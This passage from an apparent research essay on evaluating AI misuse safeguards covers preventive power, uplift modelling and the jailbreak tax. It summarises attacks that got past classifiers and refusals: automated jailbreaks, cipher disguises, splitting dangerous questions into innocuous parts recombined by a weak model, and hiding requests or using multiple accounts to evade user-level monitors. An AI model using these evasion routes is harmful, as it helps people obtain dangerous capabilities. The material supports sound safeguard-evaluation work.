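All the rates in a row come from the same attacks, so they give the preventive power against those attacks. The two safeguards together have a power of 0.99 against plain requests, 0.94 against attacks developed for refusal training, and 0.69 against attacks developed for both. Measured against refusal training alone, the classifiers have a power of 1 − 6/60, or 0.90, in the second row and 1 − 25/45, or 0.44, in the third. The baseline falls to 80% in the third row because some disguises spoil the question, and an evaluator who assumed a baseline of 100% would have missed this.

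Each column shows how much attackers gain by adapting to a particular version. Against the full system, plain requests succeed 1% of the time, prompts developed on a version without classifiers and then reused succeed 6% of the time, and attacks developed for the full system succeed 25% of the time.

The diagonal, from 100% through 60% to 25%, shows what attackers achieve when they adapt to whatever they face. Its first and last figures give the full system a power against attackers' goals of 1 − 25/100, or 0.75. This is higher than the 0.69 for the prompts themselves because it includes the questions that attackers spoiled by disguising them.

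*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* uses a related design for AI agents that browse the web. It tests several types of defence against a fixed attacker who knows nothing about the defence, an adaptive attacker who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, and a transfer attacker who reuses web pages optimised against a different agent. Also running the fixed attacker with as many attempts as the adaptive one would separate the effect of retrying from the effect of adapting, as in *AgentRedBench*.

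The design produces nine results, but experts have to develop only two sets of attacks, because software can replay them on the other versions. Every cell should use the same underlying requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge, who shouldn't know which version produced an answer.

Evaluators should also develop each attack set more than once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack twice on an undefended model, the two lists of requests on which it succeeded had a correlation of only 0.62. An evaluator who develops each set only once could mistake this random variation for an effect of the safeguard.

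To get a single preventive power from the table, the evaluator must estimate how common each kind of attack is. If 90% of attempts are plain requests and the rest are split evenly between the other two rows, the full system has a power of about 0.98. If 80% are attacks developed against both safeguards and the rest are split evenly, the power is about 0.75. The red team can fill in the table, but estimates of how common each attack is have to come from evidence about the people who try to misuse the model.

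## Does preventing attacks in a test mean preventing misuse?

A red team counts an attack as successful when the model gives the harmful answer. Misuse also requires someone to act on the answer, and most people who obtained instructions for a biological weapon would presumably fail to build one. An unprotected model can therefore comply with every request even though few of the people asking could cause the harm. A safeguard that stops 92% of attacks in a test may prevent much more or much less than 92% of the misuse the model would add without it.

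### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could estimate harm from red-team results. Their hypothetical developer worries about novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer first draws an evasion-cost curve for each tester. It relates the hours the tester spent getting past the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled, from a list written by experts on the threat. Answers earn partial credit, from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unprotected model gives. A tester who needs a new trick for every request spends time steadily, while one who finds a universal jailbreak spends most of the time at the start. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team evaluates, then fits a smooth trend to all the curves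 and extends it. The result is E(r), the time an attacker would spend evading the safeguards to get r requests fulfilled.

That time prevents misuse only if it is long enough to make attackers give up, so the method needs two more curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that a novice who spends time t on an attempt will succeed. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how much time novices are prepared to spend. With a for the number of attempts per year and D for the average damage from a success, the expected harm per year is:

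risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates the risk for three worlds, one with no assistant, one with an unprotected assistant and one with a protected assistant. (For the first world, the printed equation uses the unprotected assistant's curve. This is apparently a misprint, since the text defines a separate one.)

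The protected curve comes from the unprotected one. If a novice makes Q requests a month, a project that needs r requests takes r/Q months with the unprotected assistant. With the protected assistant, the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) months, where E(r) is the time the safeguards add. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold set in advance.

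### An example with three worlds

Suppose would-be attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, so the share still trying after t months is e^(−t/3). The act takes six months without AI, two with the unprotected model and three with the protected one. For simplicity, assume that everyone who keeps trying that long succeeds.

| World | Time needed | Chance of success | Added by the model |
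|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 months | 0.14 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 2 months | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Protected assistant | 3 months | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The safeguard removes about 38% of the added risk, although everyone who persists breaks it. This reduction comes from people who would have lasted two months but give up before three. A test with no time limit would show a 100% success rate in both arms and a preventive power of 0.

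Applying the formula for preventive power to the two success chances gives 1 − 0.37/0.51, or 28%. This is how much the safeguard reduces all successful misuse, including acts that people would have carried out without AI. It reduces the misuse that the model makes possible by 38%, which is the more relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

These success chances are far too high for a catastrophic act. If only one in a thousand of those who persist could carry it out, all three chances would be a thousand times lower, but the safeguard would still remove 38% of the added risk.

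The answer depends heavily on the attackers' patience, which no red team measures. In the table, the three completion times stay the same and only the attackers' mean patience changes.

| Mean patience | No assistant | Unprotected | Protected | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 38% |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 28% |

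The example also shows why the time to break a safeguard once is a poor measure of how much misuse it prevents. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and keeps working. In a working month of 160 hours, finding it lengthens the project from 2 months to about 2.04 and removes only 2% of the added risk when mean patience is three months. If the developer's patches forced the attacker to find 20 such jailbreaks, the 140 hours would remove about 34%. To remove 90%, the safeguards would have to add about 3.3 months.

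### Which inputs rest on judgement

The red team supplies only one of the model's inputs, the evasion time E(r). Threat experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from a success, the distribution of patience and the time-cost curve without AI. They also use tests of the assistant's capabilities to help estimate the curve for the unprotected assistant and the rate at which novices would make requests. Even E(r) depends partly on judgement, because experts decide which requests are representative and how to allow for illegal ways of getting around a ban.

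Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also list simplifying assumptions, some of which they say are false but can be made conservative. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. This leaves out people who don't try for fear that the developer will report them to the police, and people who try only because AI makes the act look feasible. Another is that attempts are independent, which would be false if someone posted a jailbreak online.

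I would be a mistake to read the output as a measured risk, but the model is useful for finding out which uncertainties matter.

A developer can, for example, simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer able to respond within a month would therefore have been fast enough. This argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

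### When a jailbroken answer is worth less

The evasion-cost curve gives partial credit because a jailbroken answer can be worse than the answer an unprotected model would have given. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Let B be the share of questions that the unprotected model answers correctly, and J the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. Then:

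jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B

The jailbreak tax is calculated like preventive power, but with correct answers in place of successful attacks, and the two can be combined. If a jailbreak gets answers to 8% of requests and the tax is 50%, the attacker gets 4% as many correct answers as the unprotected model would give, so the safeguard's power is 0.96 instead of 0.92. If the jailbreak always gets an answer, the power equals the tax.

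Only an expert can tell whether a weapon design would work, so the researchers used harmless questions with known answers. They used instructions or extra training to make Llama models refuse questions about biology or maths, then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous things such as bombs, and used versions about harmless things such as unicorns as the baseline.

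The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% on maths. Two of the attacks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, and across all the attacks its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so an evaluator can't infer one from the other. On the Llama models, an instruction that cancelled the refusal did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the jailbreaks caused the loss, not the training to refuse.

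The biology figures need some care because the questions had four options, so a model could score about 25% by guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79% without a jailbreak. Even if a jailbreak destroyed all of its knowledge, the tax would be only 68%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance just as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports smaller losses in more capable models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement, because most of Anthropic's disguised the text with ciphers, which more capable models are better at decoding.

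Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method and the strongest attack in the study, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%. On three protected models, it got 92% to 100% of harmful prompts past Anthropic's classifier. With only 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure runs from 74% to 99%, but even 74% is a high success rate. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse.

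That is sensible advice, though the loss may be greater on long projects. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced a helpful-only Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average. Small losses can also compound. If a project needs ten correct answers and a jailbreak lowers the chance of each by 7.7%, the chance of getting all ten falls by 1 − 0.923^10, or about 55%. An attacker who could check the answers and ask again would lose much less.

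### When stopping requests does not stop the project

A safeguard can stop nearly every harmful request in a test and still prevent little misuse. Many steps of a harmful project look innocuous on their own, so an attacker can ask a protected frontier model for help with those and use a weaker model without safeguards for the rest.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this strategy. The test needed questions that frontier models refuse and weak models can't answer, but existing question sets lacked at least one of these properties. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, while Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of WMDP questions.

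The researchers therefore had a capable model rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous. They kept the questions to which several compliant frontier models gave the same answer, then removed any that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was willing to answer or that weak models usually got right. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained.

OpenAI's o3 refused more than 90% of these questions when asked directly. An attacker program got 69% right by dividing them into innocuous parts and using a weak model to combine o3's answers. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. Dividing the questions was the most effective attack tested on o3 and GPT-4o, but ordinary jailbreaks did as well or better on the other four models.

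We can roughly estimate what o3's safeguards prevented by comparing an attacker's scores without o3, with an unprotected o3, and with the protected o3. If each question had four options, guessing would get 25% right. An unprotected o3 would presumably get nearly all of them right, because the researchers kept only questions on which frontier models agreed, so it would add about 75 percentage points to the attacker's score. The protected o3 added 44. On these assumptions, the safeguards removed about 40% of the help, although they stopped more than 90% of direct requests. The 40% may be too high, since dividing questions lowered accuracy on a similar set that models answered willingly.

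The researchers also tested whether detectors could recognise the attacks. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An off-the-shelf detector scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training on examples raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it judged users instead of single prompts and could see each user's most suspicious earlier prompts. But attackers could still cause many false alarms by hiding their requests among a large number of harmless ones. The defence also requires the developer to link all of an attacker's requests to one user, which is difficult if the attacker has several accounts.

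Brown and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The underlying problem still affects any safeguard that judges each request separately. This problem also undermines the uplift model's assumption that attackers send a protected model the same requests they would send an unprotected one.

An attacker can also move the project to another AI model. In the uplift model, this changes the baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the developer's assistant. The table again uses a mean patience of three months, this time with the assumption that a rival model without safeguards shortens the time needed.

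| Fastest route without the developer's model | Success without it | Success with it unprotected | Success with it protected | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 38% |
| 3.5 months | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 72% |
| 2.5 months | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 100% |

The safeguard is the same in every row, but the share of added risk it removes rises from 38% to 100% because the alternatives become more dangerous. In the last row, attackers ignore the protected model and use its rival, and 43% of them succeed. Reporting only the percentage removed would make the last row look like the best of the three, so developers also need to publish the success chances in all three worlds.

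### Better scores and safer deployments

A developer can improve a safeguard and still release a more dangerous system. Suppose a new model cuts the project in the example from two months to one, while better safeguards raise the time needed to evade them from one month to one and a half. The total time falls from 3 months to 2.5, and the attackers' chance of success rises from 0.37 to 0.43.

According to *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026), a score can support a decision such as releasing a model only if the same decision is right for every system with the same evidence. If two systems have identical scores but only one is safe to release, the evidence is incomplete. For example, two developers might both report a guarded rate of 8%, though one bans suspicious accounts and patches jailbreaks within a day while the other sells anonymous access and rarely patches anything. The paper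 recommends that benchmarks specify which decision a score is meant to support and what resources it would take to settle the cases the score leaves open.

Evaluators can also credit the wrong safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which studies AI assistants for biology research that has both helpful and harmful uses, argues that evaluators should test the whole route by which users reach a model. Two of the configurations it tested appeared to succeed, but the paper attributes both results to the model provider's behaviour rather than to the controls added afterwards. A company that moved those controls to another provider's model might not get the same protection.

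Evaluators who test parts of the route separately also need a way to combine the results. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sketches a method that covers access controls and monitoring after release as well as the model's own safeguards. The method produces "safeguard levels", which evaluators could compare with the abilities of different attackers.

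Access controls matter especially when attackers can imitate legitimate users. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that filters and checks of a user's intent are vulnerable to this imitation, because an attacker can present the same evidence as an honest researcher. If a model helps 90% of the researchers who give a certain explanation, it will also help about 90% of the impostors who copy it. The paper claims to prove that some help must still reach attackers even if the safeguard asks follow-up questions or combines evidence from repeated attempts. It concludes that reliable protection needs evidence that attackers can't copy and that is tied to how people use the answer. A red team that never imitates legitimate users would miss this problem and overestimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

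### What deployment data could add

Developers could replace some of the experts' guesses with data from real use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently OpenAI's, that lists the prevalence of jailbreaks found through monitoring and user reports as possible evidence about safeguards. It criticises the framework for not committing the developer to collect such evidence.

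The developer could use records of suspicious accounts to estimate how common each kind of attack is and how long people keep trying before they give up. The first estimate would provide weights for combining red-team results from novices and experts. The second matters because changing how long people persist moved the estimate from 28% to 64% in the example. But someone who stops using an account may have opened another one or switched to a different model instead of giving up. The developer should treat such cases as censored, like testers who stop before breaking a safeguard.

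The largest gap in deployment data is the attacks that nobody notices. Ecologists estimate how many wild animals they missed from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method can be used here. Suppose monitoring finds 60 accounts that used a jailbreak, outside reports identify 40, and 12 accounts are on both lists. Monitoring caught 12 of the 40 reported accounts, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all such accounts, there are about 60/0.30, or 200, of which 112 are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if the same conspicuous accounts tend to appear on both lists, and skilled attackers may appear on neither.

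Deployment data also lack a comparison group without safeguards, because no responsible developer would switch them off for randomly chosen users. A developer could instead randomly assign accounts to the current safeguards or to a new version expected to be at least as strong, and monitor both groups in the same way. This would show whether the new version reduces successful jailbreaks among real users. Catastrophic misuse is too rare for such a trial to measure, so estimates of the new version's effect on it would still depend on a model like the one Clymer and colleagues propose.
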